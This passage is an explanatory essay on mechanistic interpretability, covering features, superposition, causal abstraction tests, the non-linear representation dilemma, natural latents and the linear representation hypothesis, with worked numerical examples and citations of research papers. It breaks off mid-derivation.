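# Whether large neural networks admit high-level abstractions built on linear feature directions

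## What is being asked, and where did the question come from?

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to work out how a trained neural network arrives at its outputs. Most people in the field picture a network's internal state as a sum of "features", each a property of the input or of the network's own processing, such as a text being in French or a piece of code having a security hole. This picture has been useful, but the number of features is very large. In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), Chris Olah, a co-founder of the company and of the field, reported that his team had found 13 million features in its language model Claude, and that these seemed to be only a small fraction of the total. They included features for some San Francisco neighbourhoods, yet Claude could also answer questions about small coffee shops and street corners there. Olah guessed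 that each neighbourhood had a hundred or more such places, which suggests at least a hundred times as many features, most of them very rare.

A person working eight hours a day, 250 days a year, would need about 108 years to spend one minute on each of the 13 million features, and would still not know how any two of them interact.

The question is whether large neural networks, especially language models, can be described using far fewer variables than they have features, in a way that still predicts what they do. Such a description is a high-level abstraction. People rely on similar abstractions elsewhere. For example, a doctor can treat a heart without a list of its cells, and a shopkeeper can act on a price without following the trades behind it.

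### The working vocabulary

A neural network is a long calculation in layers. In the simplest kind, each neuron multiplies the numbers from the previous layer by its own weights, adds up the results, and passes the total on if it is positive. Training adjusts the weights in many small steps to improve the network's outputs. An activation is the list of numbers (a vector) that the network computes at one point in the calculation while processing an input.

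Most language models are transformers. A transformer keeps a vector for each word or piece of a word in the text, and every layer reads from that vector and adds to it. Researchers call this vector the residual stream. After the last layer, the model turns it into probabilities for the next word.

In the linear picture, a feature is a direction in the space of possible activations, and its strength is how far the activation extends that way. Real activations have thousands of entries, but two are enough to show the idea. Suppose the direction (0.6, 0.8) stands for "this text is in French" and (0.8, −0.6) for "this text is about food". A French recipe might produce

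5 × (0.6, 0.8) + 2 × (0.8, −0.6) = (4.6, 2.8).

Neither 4.6 nor 2.8 means anything alone. But because the two directions are at right angles, anyone who knows them can recover each strength by multiplying the activation by the corresponding direction, entry by entry, and adding the results. This gives 4.6 × 0.6 + 2.8 × 0.8 = 5 for French and 4.6 × 0.8 − 2.8 × 0.6 = 2 for food.

The linear representation hypothesis is that networks generally represent concepts as linear directions. They could instead represent them nonlinearly. In a 2024 interview, published in the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Dario Amodei*, Olah described a neuron that means one thing when it fires between one and two, and something entirely different between three and four. The best-known early hint of linearity came from models that assign a vector to every word. Subtracting the vector for "man" from the vector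 for "king" and adding the vector for "woman" gives a result close to the vector for "queen".

One difficulty is that a space has only as many directions at right angles to one another as it has dimensions, so a thousand dimensions hold only a thousand. As Olah remarked, Italy might not make a list of the 500 most important concepts in English, once plurals, verbs and the like are counted, and yet models have no trouble with Italy. The proposed explanation is superposition, in which the network uses more directions than it has dimensions and lets them overlap slightly. If we add a third direction to the example, (1, 0) for "this text is about sport", the French recipe gets a reading of 4.6 for sport even though it doesn't mention sport. Such interference ruins the scheme in two dimensions, but thousands of dimensions have space for a vast number of directions that are almost at right angles,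 and the errors can stay small because any one text involves few concepts.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network used to undo this packing. It rewrites each activation as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary, which it learns from the activations without anyone specifying concepts such as French or food in advance. People or other language models then examine the inputs on which each direction is active and give it a label. The 13 million features came from such a dictionary.

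A circuit is a set of features and the weighted connections through which they carry out a computation, such as detecting a car from windows above and wheels below. A linear probe is a weighted sum of activations that researchers fit to labelled examples to read one chosen concept. Steering means adding a direction to a model's activations to change its behaviour. Adding 4 × (0.8, −0.6) to the recipe gives (7.8, 0.4), which raises food from 2 to 6 and leaves French at 5. Ablation means removing a component or direction to see what stops working. Removing the recipe's French part leaves (1.6, −1.2).

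People have used "linear" to mean three different things: word arithmetic, successful probes and successful steering. At first sight, these have no obvious connection. Veitch (2023), in *What (and Why) is a Linear Representation?*, warned against assuming that a direction good for one purpose will be good for another just because the arithmetic is the same.

### From circuits to organs

The question about high-level abstractions came out of work on individual neurons and weights. Interpretability researchers had mostly looked for simple explanations of a whole network's behaviour. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) proposed spending thousands of hours on single neurons and weights instead, as early microscope users had studied cells. They made three claims, which they called speculative: features are the basic units of networks and correspond to directions, features connect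 into circuits that people can study rigorously, and similar features and circuits form in different networks.

Their best evidence came from InceptionV1, a network that classifies photographs. Some of its neurons respond to curves, each at its own angle. The team checked these neurons in seven ways. For example, they looked at which photographs made a neuron fire, rotated those photographs and saw the neuron for the next angle respond instead, and worked out from the weights how the neuron detects curves. Finally, they used their understanding to set all the weights of a curve detector by hand, and it behaved much like the original.

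The researchers found a clean car detector in one layer, but in the next layer the network had spread "car" over several neurons that mainly detected dogs, which they called superposition. They also kept finding the same patterns of connection in different circuits, and guessed that these "motifs" might eventually matter more than any individual circuit. So from the start, they wanted a level of description above the circuit.

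In *Branch Specialization*, Voss and colleagues (2021) asked whether artificial neural networks have anything comparable to the large abstractions of anatomy, such as the heart or the respiratory system. Most circuits work, they wrote, had been a study of "tiny little veins". Their candidate for a larger structure was the tendency of related neurons to gather in the same branch of a vision network.

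Two years later, Olah quoted the passage at length in *Interpretability Dreams* (2023), an informal essay on where the research might lead. By then he was working on language models, in which superposition had made larger structures much harder to find, so he had to take most of his examples from the older vision work. *Interpretability Dreams* added an argument for why the larger structures matter. The volume of activation space grows exponentially with the number of dimensions, so nobody can inspect it region by region. Features divide the space into parts that a person can think about one at a time, but there may be too many features to think about. If so, the hope is that the features are themselves organised into larger structures that people can understand. Olah compared this to a large database, which people can understand despite its many entries because it has a structure. He found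 it encouraging that some features come in families that differ only in one variable, such as the angle of a curve. He also called nearly everything in the essay extremely speculative.

In a mid-2024 Anthropic update, he wrote that a year earlier he would have named superposition as the field's most important problem, and might have put second the problem of turning millions of understandable pieces into an understanding of the whole. Researchers had since made a lot of progress on superposition with sparse autoencoders, which made the second problem harder to put off. On the Lex Fridman Podcast that year, he said that mechanistic interpretability, if it succeeds, will be a kind of microbiology of neural networks, but that people want "something more like anatomy". Most of the questions he cared about were macroscopic, and there was "this ladder to climb" to reach them.

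Two of the leading teams have since stopped treating full reverse-engineering as their main job. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) announced that the group at Google DeepMind had turned from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems it could work on directly. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) described a similar shift at Anthropic, from full decomposition to safety work that should produce results within 6 to 18 months. Lindsey also listed new research on "model cognition at different levels of abstraction", so interest in higher levels has continued even without the plan to finish the lowest level first.

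One method from the same company replaces the list of features with prose. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train one copy of a language model to describe an activation in ordinary English and another copy to rebuild the activation from that description alone. A paragraph of English describes the activation at a higher level than a table of feature strengths does. However, the training rewards accurate rebuilding and does not directly reward truthful explanations, so the researchers had to check the explanations by other means.

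### The case for starting at the bottom

Olah argues for beginning with single neurons, though he concedes that this looks odd when the interesting questions are large ones, such as whether a model deceives its users. He reasons that networks are very easy to misread at a high level. A large network computes so many things that some of them will correlate with almost any plausible hypothesis, including a false one.

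His example is a dog-head detector. A vision model trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs that includes many dogs, reliably develops one. The layer just before it has detectors only for things like snouts, fur and eyes. A linear probe for dog heads would still score very well on that earlier layer, because a snout with fur and eyes nearly always belongs to a dog's head. A researcher looking for a dog-head detector would therefore wrongly conclude that the earlier layer has one.

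Steering might not expose the mistake either. Pushing the activation along the probe's direction would strengthen the snout, fur and eye features together, and the next layer would probably respond just as it does to a dog. One would have to change each feature separately to see that there were several. The weights also contain structure that a yes-or-no probe could never reveal. Olah and colleagues found that InceptionV1 handles left-facing and right-facing dog heads in two mirrored pathways, which inhibit each other over three layers before the network merges them.

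Small circuits could therefore serve as a foundation. Someone who understands a small circuit should be able to predict what will change when they edit its weights, and for the smallest circuits they can derive the prediction mathematically. But such statements cover very little of what a model does, and Olah never proposed to stay at that level. Programmers do not write in machine instructions, and mathematicians seldom argue from axioms, but both can translate a doubtful claim into those terms to check it.

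He thinks superposition is another reason researchers cannot go straight to the organs. A network that has to share neurons among features does best to combine features that rarely occur together, like cars and dogs, because these interfere least. Someone who looks at the raw neurons therefore sees unrelated features mixed together and related ones scattered. If larger structures exist, this packing hides them, and they should become visible only after researchers separate the features.

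All this is a strong argument against trusting probes, but a weaker one for completing the lowest level before attempting a higher one, since the lowest level may be impossible to complete. Olah has compared very rare features to dark matter because they could be the great majority of features and it may never be practical to resolve them. In that case, any high-level description will have to rest on an incomplete lower level. How much the early dog-head "detector" matters also depends on what the description is for. On ordinary photographs, the probe predicts well whether the network is about to find a dog, but it would go wrong on a picture with a snout, an eye and a patch of fur in unconnected places.

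### Three claims that people run together

Discussions of features often slide between three claims, and evidence for one then passes as evidence for the others.

The most basic claim, that features are linear, concerns how a network stores a single concept. In Anthropic's update, Olah reduced it to two properties: concepts combine by addition, and a concept grows more intense as its vector grows longer. He no longer required each feature to be a single line. The days of the week, for example, might form a continuous family of directions, with midnight on Tuesday lying between Tuesday and Wednesday. Most existing methods would still work in that case, with little change. But if addition and scaling failed, researchers would be "back to the drawing board" and would have to reconsider basic questions, such as how to think about the weights.

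Features can be linear without being organised into larger structures. A network that had memorised ten million unrelated facts and gave each its own direction would satisfy the linear representation hypothesis perfectly but have no such structures. Real models are surely more organised than that, but Olah allows that there could be very many features for memorised material, and nobody should expect all of them to fall into families.

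In practice, the most important claim is that one can predict what the network does from the larger structures, without looking at the details beneath them. The heart is a useful abstraction because, for many purposes, it affects the rest of the body only through how much blood it pumps and how fast. A group of features might be real and densely connected, but if its effect on the rest of the network depends on exactly which members are active, one still has to look at the details.

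People can also learn to predict a system's behaviour before they know its parts. As Olah points out, biologists studied how traits pass from parents to offspring long before anyone knew that DNA was responsible. Similarly, someone might find a few variables that predict a language model's behaviour well even if the linear hypothesis is in doubt or false.

In such cases, we learn from the finer theory where the coarse one breaks down. Olah's example is the ideal gas law, which works very well until the gas condenses into a liquid. Such breakdowns are a large part of the worry about language models. Olah would like interpretability to support statements such as "a model will never lie", which are about the worst case in unfamiliar situations, not average behaviour. He sketches a way to do this using a complete set of features. A high-level abstraction leaves out most of those features by design,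 so anyone who relies on one to support such statements needs another way of knowing when it will fail.

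## What would count as a clean abstraction of a network?

A high-level description of a network is a clean abstraction if its variables correspond to something in the network, changing them has the effect the description predicts, and the details beneath them make no difference. The description is safe to rely on only if it meets all three conditions.

Researchers have tried to make this idea precise in two ways. Causal abstraction tests a proposed description of a network by changing something in the network, making the matching change in the description, and checking whether the results agree. The theory of natural latents starts from the outside world and identifies variables that different observers must share, even if the rest of their models have nothing in common.

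### Swapping one variable

The neuroscientist David Marr distinguished three levels for describing an information-processing system: what it computes and why, the algorithm it uses, and the physical machinery that runs the algorithm. Anyone who has a neural network's weights knows the machinery completely, since they can repeat every multiplication. They can also observe the network's behaviour by running it, but they don't know the algorithm. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2025) sets out when an algorithm that a person can follow is a faithful simplification of a network, and when it is only plausible.

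Suppose a network takes three numbers, a, b and c, and always returns their sum. Someone guesses that it first computes S = a + b and then adds c. This guess is the high-level model. It consists of variables (a, b, c, S and the output) and a rule for computing each variable that is not an input. Correct answers cannot confirm the guess, because a network that first computed b + c would give the same answers.

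To test the guess, we also need an alignment map, which specifies which part of the network corresponds to S and which activations there correspond to each value of S. The simplest kind of map assigns a separate group of neurons to each high-level variable and ignores the rest. Geiger and colleagues show that every map of this kind combines three simplifications: dropping some variables, merging several variables into one, and treating several values of a variable as one.

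We test the guess with an interchange intervention. We run the network on a base input (1, 2, 3) and get 6, then on a source input (4, 5, 6) and get 15. In the source run, S should be 4 + 5 = 9. We then run the base input again, but in the part of the network aligned with S, we substitute the activations from the source run. If the guess is right, the network should add 9 and 3 and output 12.

An output of 12 is only weak evidence, though. If that part of the network held b + c instead, the swap would carry over 11, and adding the base value of a, which is 1, would also give 12. A Stanford AI Lab blog post introducing the method avoids this problem by using 1, 3, 5 as the base input, so a swap of a + b should give 14 and a swap of b + c should give 12. In practice, researchers run many swaps. The interchange intervention accuracy is the proportion of swaps after which the network's output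 matches the high-level model's. A network can answer every ordinary question correctly and still score badly on this measure.

Formally, there are two routes to the same place. One can intervene on the network, run it, and translate the resulting state into high-level terms. Or one can translate the intervention first and carry it out in the high-level model. Causal abstraction holds when both routes always agree:

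τ(result of running the network after intervention i) = result of running the high-level model after intervention ω(i),

where τ translates states and ω translates interventions.

This also covers the condition that details make no difference. The network can reach S = 9 from 4 + 5 or from 8 + 1, and a swap from either should have the same effect. *Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems* (2026) treats this as a prerequisite, requiring that any two detailed states with the same high-level label lead to the same high-level output under intervention. If swapping in 8 + 1 gave 13 instead of 12, someone who knew only that S was 9 could not predict the output.

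A variable seldom has its own neurons in a network, so researchers usually look for directions instead. For example, the adding network might have a hidden layer of two neurons, with activations 0.6S + 0.8c and 0.8S − 0.6c. Its output is 1.4 times the first plus 0.2 times the second, which always equals S + c. The base input produces the activation (4.2, 0.6), and the source input produces (10.2, 3.6).

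| What we copy from the source run | Activation afterwards | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | (4.2, 0.6) | 6 |
| The first neuron | (10.2, 0.6) | 14.4 |
| The second neuron | (4.2, 3.6) | 6.6 |
| The reading along the direction (0.6, 0.8) | (7.8, 5.4) | 12 |

S corresponds to the direction (0.6, 0.8) rather than to either neuron alone. Distributed alignment search finds such directions by training a rotation of the axes while keeping the network's weights fixed. The rotation is trained so that the effects of swaps along the new axes match the high-level model as often as possible.

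An early success came from a task called hierarchical equality. The network receives two pairs of objects and must output whether both pairs match or both pairs differ. The obvious algorithm checks whether each pair matches, then compares the two results. As Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) recount in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, researchers could not find this algorithm in a trained network by grouping its neurons, but they found it after rotating the network's activation space.

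### When the map does the work

Nothing in the definition of causal abstraction limits the map to rotations. Any reversible function will do, however complicated. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that with no limit on the map, every algorithm for a task is a causal abstraction of every network that solves the task, at least for the kind of swaps that researchers use in practice. The proof needs five assumptions:

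- One could in principle list all the possible inputs, as one can with texts.
- No layer loses information, so different inputs always produce different activations. The researchers show that this is almost certain for a transformer with random weights, if one ignores rounding.
- At every layer, for each possible output, there is some activation that leads to it.
- The network has enough neurons, in a suitable order, to hold the algorithm's steps.
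- The network solves the task.

None of these is outlandish, although the researchers concede that the conditions on information and outputs can fail in some settings.

In the adding network, the trick works roughly like this. Each input produces a unique pattern of activations, so a sufficiently complicated map can identify the input from its pattern. A swap combines part of one pattern with part of another, and this combination need not occur in any normal run. The map can therefore translate it into any activation not already taken, including one that makes the network output 12. This works even if the network doesn't compute a + b, because the answers are built into the map.

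Sutter and colleagues showed that such maps can be learned in practice. They used a reversible neural network as the map and tested it on a small three-layer network trained on the hierarchical equality task. With linear maps, the score for the obvious algorithm fell sharply at the third layer, which would suggest that the two intermediate results are easier to find early in the network. With non-linear maps, the score was almost perfect at every layer, so the scores no longer supported that conclusion. The most complicated map still scored over 80% on an untrained network with random weights, where guessing would score about 50%.

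The results were more extreme for language models from Pythia, an openly available family. The researchers tested them on sentences in which two people appear and one gives something to the other. If the sentence names Kristi and Juana, and Kristi gives a mango to someone, the next word should be "Juana". The proposed algorithm had a single intermediate variable, for the order in which the names occur. Of the models tested, only those with 160 million and 410 million parameters ever learn this task, yet the non-linear maps scored 100% on untrained models of every size. The theorem does not cover this case, since it assumes that the network can do the task.

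A high score with such a map therefore cannot show that the network runs the algorithm. The paper calls the resulting problem the non-linear representation dilemma. Researchers who allow only linear maps may miss variables that the network stores in some other way, but if they allow every map, they will find every algorithm in every network.

This problem is familiar from older philosophical debates about computation, in which Hilary Putnam and John Searle argued that almost any object runs almost any program if one is free to choose how physical states correspond to computational states. Geiger, Harding and Icard treat the new theorem as a stronger version of that argument. They are inclined to accept that the network does, in a minimal sense, implement all these algorithms, because anyone who has one of the maps can use it to control the network's outputs. But they deny that all these true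 claims are explanatory. People almost always want to understand how a network behaves on inputs they haven't tried, and a contrived map is of little help with those.

Sutter and colleagues have evidence for this. A map they trained on sentences with one set of names failed on sentences with another set. But their maps did work on new sentences with familiar names, so the usual test on held-back examples would not have exposed the trick.

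### What linear maps can establish

A rotation can't compare two names or look up an answer. Choosing one direction in a layer of 16 neurons means adjusting only 15 numbers, and the same direction has to work for every pair of inputs. If swaps along it have the predicted effect on thousands of pairs, the network itself has probably already largely separated that variable from the others. A quantity that lies along a direction is also easy for later layers to use, because each layer begins by taking weighted sums.

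A claim about linear maps also has content, because it can be false. In the 410-million-parameter Pythia model, the linear map's score rose roughly as the model learned the task and came close to perfect only at the end of training, while the most complicated non-linear map scored almost perfectly throughout. Sutter and colleagues say this inclines them towards the linear representation hypothesis, but admit that they cannot justify the inclination formally. They advise deciding case by case, and using linear maps where there is independent reason to think the features are linear.

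If the restriction is wrong, a low score could mean either that the network lacks the variable or that it stores the variable in a way no direction can capture, as some small networks do. This matters most when people want to show that something is absent. For example, a developer who finds no direction for "the user is wrong but would like me to agree" can't conclude that the network lacks that variable.

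Linear maps also produce false positives. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) begins with a thought experiment about a language model that correctly writes "the keys are" and "the key is". An experimenter adds one neuron that records whether the subject of a sentence is male or female. No other part of the model uses this neuron, so the model behaves exactly as before. The experimenter then looks for evidence of an absurd rule, that men take singular verbs and women take plural ones.

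We can write each activation as two numbers. The first is the value of the useless gender neuron, −1 for male and +1 for female. The second is the value along the direction that controls the verb, negative for singular and positive for plural. "The man" gives (−1, −1) and "the woman" gives (+1, −1), since both are singular. If we replace the value for "the man" along the diagonal (1, 1) with the value for "the woman", the activation moves from (−1, −1) to (0, 0). The verb value is now neither singular nor plural, although the model never uses gender to choose a verb. A linear map that can also stretch and skew the axes can make the verb value clearly plural, so that the swap has exactly the effect the absurd rule predicts.

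The researchers found this in real models. In Pythia with a billion parameters, they trained a map, consisting of a rotation and then a linear adjustment of just two dimensions, that made the gender of the subject appear to control the verb. They also studied the hypothesis, which other researchers had taken seriously, that a model doing two-digit addition has a variable for carrying the one. If it does, replacing the "carry" in 27 + 64 = 91 with the "no carry" from 18 + 11 = 29 should give 81. Rotations alone had failed to find such a variable in Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, but the slightly more flexible map succeeded. When the researchers then removed the two dimensions that the map used, the model still got 98.8% of additions right, compared with 99.1% before. Models can sometimes compensate for a missing part, so this doesn't prove that the dimensions are normally unused, but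 it is hard to believe that the model normally carries the one there.

These features were recognizable as spurious because the direction that separated the inputs was at right angles to the direction that changed the output. For one genuine feature, whether the subject is singular or plural, the two directions could be aligned. A passing score is therefore necessary for a clean abstraction, but researchers should also check that the network distinguishes its inputs along the direction that drives its outputs, and that removing this direction disrupts the network's behavior.

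### Variables that two observers must share

Causal abstraction can test a high-level model, but someone has to propose the model first. The natural abstraction hypothesis, whose main proponent is the alignment researcher John Wentworth, suggests where to look. It holds that very different minds learning about the same world will tend to arrive at roughly the same high-level concepts. In the 2022 AXRP podcast episode *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth*, he described how biologists' models of the bacterium E. coli become enormous systems of equations. The bacterium seems to be pursuing something, but you can't see this from the equations, and he compared the experience to looking inside a neural network.

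Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, formalized part of this idea. They imagine two observers, Alice and Bob, who make the same predictions but may have quite different models of the world. In the example from *Why Care About Natural Latents?*, Alice thinks of a series of numbers as rolls of a biased die, while Bob predicts the same numbers with a large neural network. The die's bias is a latent in Alice's model, meaning a variable that she does not observe directly. The question is whether she can be sure that Bob's model contains it too.

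A coin is simpler than a die. Suppose Alice and Bob watch 1,000 flips of a coin with an unknown bias, and call the first 500 flips X₁ and the last 500 X₂. A latent Λ is natural if it meets two conditions:

- **Mediation.** For someone who knows Λ, X₁ gives no further information about X₂. In symbols, P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) × P(X₂ | Λ).
- **Redundancy.** X₁ alone is enough to work out Λ, and so is X₂ alone.

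The coin's bias meets the mediation condition exactly. Before we know the bias, many heads in the first half lead us to expect many in the second, but once we know it, the first half no longer helps us predict the second. The bias meets the redundancy condition approximately. For a roughly fair coin, the typical error of an estimate from 500 flips is √(0.5 × 0.5 / 500), or about 0.02, so the two halves give nearly the same estimate.

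Other variables fail one condition or the other. The complete record of the first 500 flips trivially mediates, because someone who has it can learn nothing more from X₁, but nobody could reconstruct it from the last 500. The fact that the object is a coin is obvious from either half, but doesn't explain why the two halves have similar numbers of heads. The choice of parts also matters. If X₁ and X₂ were single flips, neither would tell us much about the bias, so the bias would no longer be a natural latent.

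The main theorem assumes that Alice and Bob assign the same probabilities to X₁ and X₂, that they divide the observations the same way, and that both their latents satisfy mediation. Under these assumptions, Alice's latent is guaranteed to be a function of Bob's, whichever latent he uses, if and only if hers also satisfies redundancy.

Since Bob's latent mediates between X₁ and X₂, it must contain everything they have in common. That includes Alice's latent, because either of them reveals it. The redundancy condition, that Alice can work out her latent from either X₁ or X₂, is also necessary. Bob could use X₁ as his latent, since X₁ mediates trivially, or he could use X₂, so Alice's latent is certain to be a function of his only if she can work it out from either one. If both have natural latents, each can calculate the other's.

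The result still holds approximately when the two conditions are only approximately met. Wentworth and Lorell take a coin whose bias could be anything, flip it 1,000 times, and note whether heads or tails came up more often. Another 1,000 flips will nearly always have the same majority. On average, knowing the second batch leaves 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the majority in the first, where one bit is the uncertainty between two equally likely options. The theorem then guarantees that knowing the bias leaves at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about the majority. Nearly all the uncertainty comes from coins that are almost fair.

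Much work remains before anyone can apply this to a trained network, starting with showing that a natural latent exists, and often none does. Temperature is a good candidate because it can be measured from any sizeable chunk of a gas, and distant chunks have little else in common. It is much less clear which separate parts of the world would each be enough to tell whether a person is being honest.

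The assumption that both observers make the same predictions is also a strong one when the observers are a person and a language model. A commenter on the forum version of *Natural Latents* points out that the theorems do not always hold when the agreement is only approximate. A network's latents also aren't given in advance, so researchers would need to find some function of its activations and show that this function mediates between the chosen parts of the world.

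Even then, the theorem guarantees only that a translation exists, and the translation could be as complicated as the maps that Sutter and his colleagues trained on random networks. The theorem also concerns only what an observer's variables contain, so the network might hold a natural latent and never use it, as with the idle gender neuron. At best, researchers could use natural latents to predict which variables a network contains, but they would still have to intervene on the network to learn whether it uses them.

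### Compression, prediction and range

Neither theory requires a description to be simple. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) notes that every circuit is an interpretation of itself, though not a very useful one. At the other extreme, a model with only an input and an output is also a valid causal abstraction, but it omits everything in between. So having few variables must be a separate requirement, and a useful description should still cover some of what happens inside the network.

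Counting only the variables would be misleading, because the alignment map is part of the description too. In the two-neuron example, the map for S is a single direction, but a map can also be a large, reversible network with eight layers, which someone would have to understand in its own right. Researchers who used probes spent years on the same question of how much complexity a given level of accuracy justifies, and did not settle it.

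Prediction on new inputs is a harder test to pass by accident. A general procedure for checking whether a price lies between two others should work in Turkish lira as well as in Canadian dollars. In *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025) used variables of this kind to predict when language models would answer correctly. One method checked whether the model was still computing the key variables, and the other used the values of those variables directly. The tasks included manipulating symbols, recalling facts and following instructions. On unfamiliar kinds of input, both methods predicted correctness better than methods using features chosen without regard to their causal role. This is good evidence that some high-level variables are more than artefacts of the map, though the methods predicted only whether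 an answer would be right, which is much less than predicting the answer itself.

The evidence also has to support the kind of claim being made. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) uses the computer scientist Judea Pearl's hierarchy, which separates what we can learn by observing, by intervening, and by reasoning about what would have happened otherwise. If we use a probe to find that a feature is active whenever a model refuses a request, we have only made an observation, and we would need to intervene on the feature before saying that it controls refusals.

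An average score also does not show where a description fails. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026) offers a statistical method for judging how well a simple model matches a network under interventions. But the method takes the alignment map as given, and its averages depend on the inputs and interventions the researcher chooses.

Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues give a small example of an approximate abstraction whose average error doesn't show when it fails. The abstraction is a model of addition that rounds every number down to a multiple of ten. It computes 21 + 64 as 20 + 60 = 80, which is correct because 85 also rounds down to 80. But it also computes 27 + 64 as 80, although 91 rounds down to 90. Over all pairs of numbers, the model is exactly right 55% of the time and wrong by ten the other 45%, so its average error is 4.5. It fails whenever the last digits add up to ten or more,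 and someone who knows this rule can use the model safely despite its poor average.

In *Bucketing the Good Apples* (2026), Li, Tan and colleagues look for such rules in networks. They trained GPT-2 small, an early language model, on a logic puzzle whose answer is true if A and B are both true, or if C is. The model got 99.7% of the puzzles right. They found a location partway through the model that seemed to hold the final answer, but swaps there worked only about 78% of the time. They then sorted the inputs into groups within which almost every swap worked.

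One group consisted mainly of the inputs for which A and B were not both true. In those cases the answer is C, so a location that holds only C looks as if it holds the answer. If A, B and C are independent and each true half the time, such a location should score 13/16, or about 81%, close to the measured figure. The score was thus imperfect because the description was almost exactly right in each of two situations but did not distinguish between them. The researchers added "A and B" as a separate variable, repeated the procedure, and eventually recovered the whole structure of the puzzle. They also trained a classifier that could identify which group a new input belonged to, so that a user could know in advance whether the simple description would hold.

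Before sorting the inputs, Li and colleagues discard those that the model gets wrong, to separate failures of the explanation from failures of the model. The resulting boundary therefore shows only where a description holds among the model's correct answers. This gap matters for safety because the people who most need a description are often trying to predict the model's mistakes.

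## How far are concepts stored as straight directions?

Most tests for high-level variables use linear maps, which makes sense only if networks store concepts as directions. This idea is called the linear representation hypothesis. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby et al., 2026) counted 11 new papers using the phrase in 2023 and 447 in 2025. Many of these papers assume the hypothesis to justify a method, and they don't all use the term in the same sense.

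### Three senses of "linear"

A language model makes its prediction by comparing two kinds of vector. It computes one vector for the text so far, and it has a fixed vector for every word it could output. Multiplying the two entry by entry and adding the results gives the word's score, and words with higher scores get higher probabilities. Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, used this last step to define three senses in which a concept such as male/female can be linear:

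- The difference between the word vectors for "king" and "queen" points the same way as the difference between "man" and "woman", and so on for every such pair.
- A probe can read from the text's vector how likely the next word is to be the female one of a pair.
- Adding a fixed vector to the text's vector makes female words more likely and leaves unrelated concepts, such as the language, unchanged.

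If the difference between word vectors points the same way for every pair that differs in a concept, such as "king" and "queen", then that direction provably also works as a probe for the concept. The score for "queen" minus the score for "king" is the dot product of the text's vector and the difference between the two word vectors. Because all such differences share a direction, one set of weights serves for every pair.

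Steering may need a different direction from probing. Suppose that in a two-dimensional model the word-pair direction is (1, 0) for male to female and (1, 1) for English to French. Adding (1, 0) to the text's vector raises both the female and French readings by 1, so the model would drift into French. The right direction for steering is (1, −1), which is 45 degrees from the probing direction (1, 0), because adding it raises the female reading by 1 and the French reading by 1 − 1 = 0.

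The word-pair direction and the steering direction coincide if concepts that can vary independently are at right angles. Training does not ensure this, because stretching and skewing all the word vectors leaves the predictions exactly the same if the text vectors are changed to compensate. Park and colleagues therefore introduced another way of measuring angles, the causal inner product, which puts independent concepts at right angles by definition. They proved that the two directions are the same under this measure, and showed how to estimate it from how word vectors vary across the vocabulary.

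"The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models" reports tests of 27 concepts in the 7-billion-parameter version of LLaMA-2, an open model from Meta. For every concept except the relation between a thing and its part, the vector differences between paired words lined up much better than those between random words. After the words "Long live the", adding enough of the male-to-female vector made "queen" the most likely next word and pushed "king" out of the top five.

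The evidence about right angles is weaker. In a space with thousands of dimensions, almost any two directions are nearly at right angles, and *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* argues that the reported pattern appears almost everywhere, including where it should not. The method also needs pairs of single words, and *Toward a Flexible Framework for Linear Representation Hypothesis Using Maximum Likelihood Estimation* (2025) points out that truthfulness has no such pairs. Park et al. later extended the approach to concepts without an opposite, such as being an animal, and estimated vectors for more than 900 of them in *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*.

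These theorems cover only the model's final layer, which is a more serious limit. Lee and colleagues found that probes and steering usually work best in the middle layers, and nobody has yet explained why. They also stress that results depend heavily on exactly which feature is chosen. In a model trained on games of Othello, linear probes were only 62–75% accurate at classifying pieces as black or white, but 99% accurate at classifying them as belonging to the player about to move or to the opponent. Someone who probed only for colour might have concluded that the model stores the board non-linearly.

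For this reason, Lee and colleagues want researchers to specify the model, layer, feature and data in every claim of linearity, and to state whether the claim concerns what the activations contain or what the model uses. Without these details, the hypothesis is either that all features are linear, which already has counterexamples, or that some are, which no experiment could refute.

### Why training might produce directions

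Jiang, Rajendran and colleagues (2024), in *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models*, argue that learning to predict the next word is enough to favour storing concepts as straight directions. In their simplified model of language, each text settles some yes-or-no concepts and leaves others open. For example, "The ruler of a kingdom is a" settles that the next word refers to a royal person, but not whether that person is male or female.

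When a text does settle the gender, the word of the wrong gender should have a probability of zero, but the formula that turns scores into probabilities never gives exactly zero. Training can therefore always improve the prediction a little by pushing the scores for "king" and "queen" further apart. The difference between their vectors keeps growing and turns towards the direction that separates female texts from male texts by the widest margin. That direction depends on the texts, not on the pair of words, so "man" and "woman" end up separated along it too.

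Jiang and colleagues proved this for a simplified version of the training problem in which the text vectors stay fixed. They also argued that the text and word vectors should align when both are trained. If they are right, linearity comes more from the task than from the transformer's design. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026) describes a related theorem that, under certain conditions, models with the same output probabilities either all have such linear properties or all lack them.

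In practice, the differences are seldom perfectly parallel. Yang, Saxe and Latham (2026), in *How are linear representations learned?*, worked out exactly how parallel they become as a small network is trained on red and blue squares and circles. They subtract the activation for a red circle from that for a red square, do the same for the blue shapes, and take the cosine of the angle between the two differences. A cosine of 1 means shape has the same direction whatever the colour, and 0 means the two directions are at right angles. If the cosine is high, a shape probe fitted only to red objects will also work on blue ones.

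For a network without non-linear steps, the cosine at the end of training is

(1 − √(ab)) / (1 + √(ab)).

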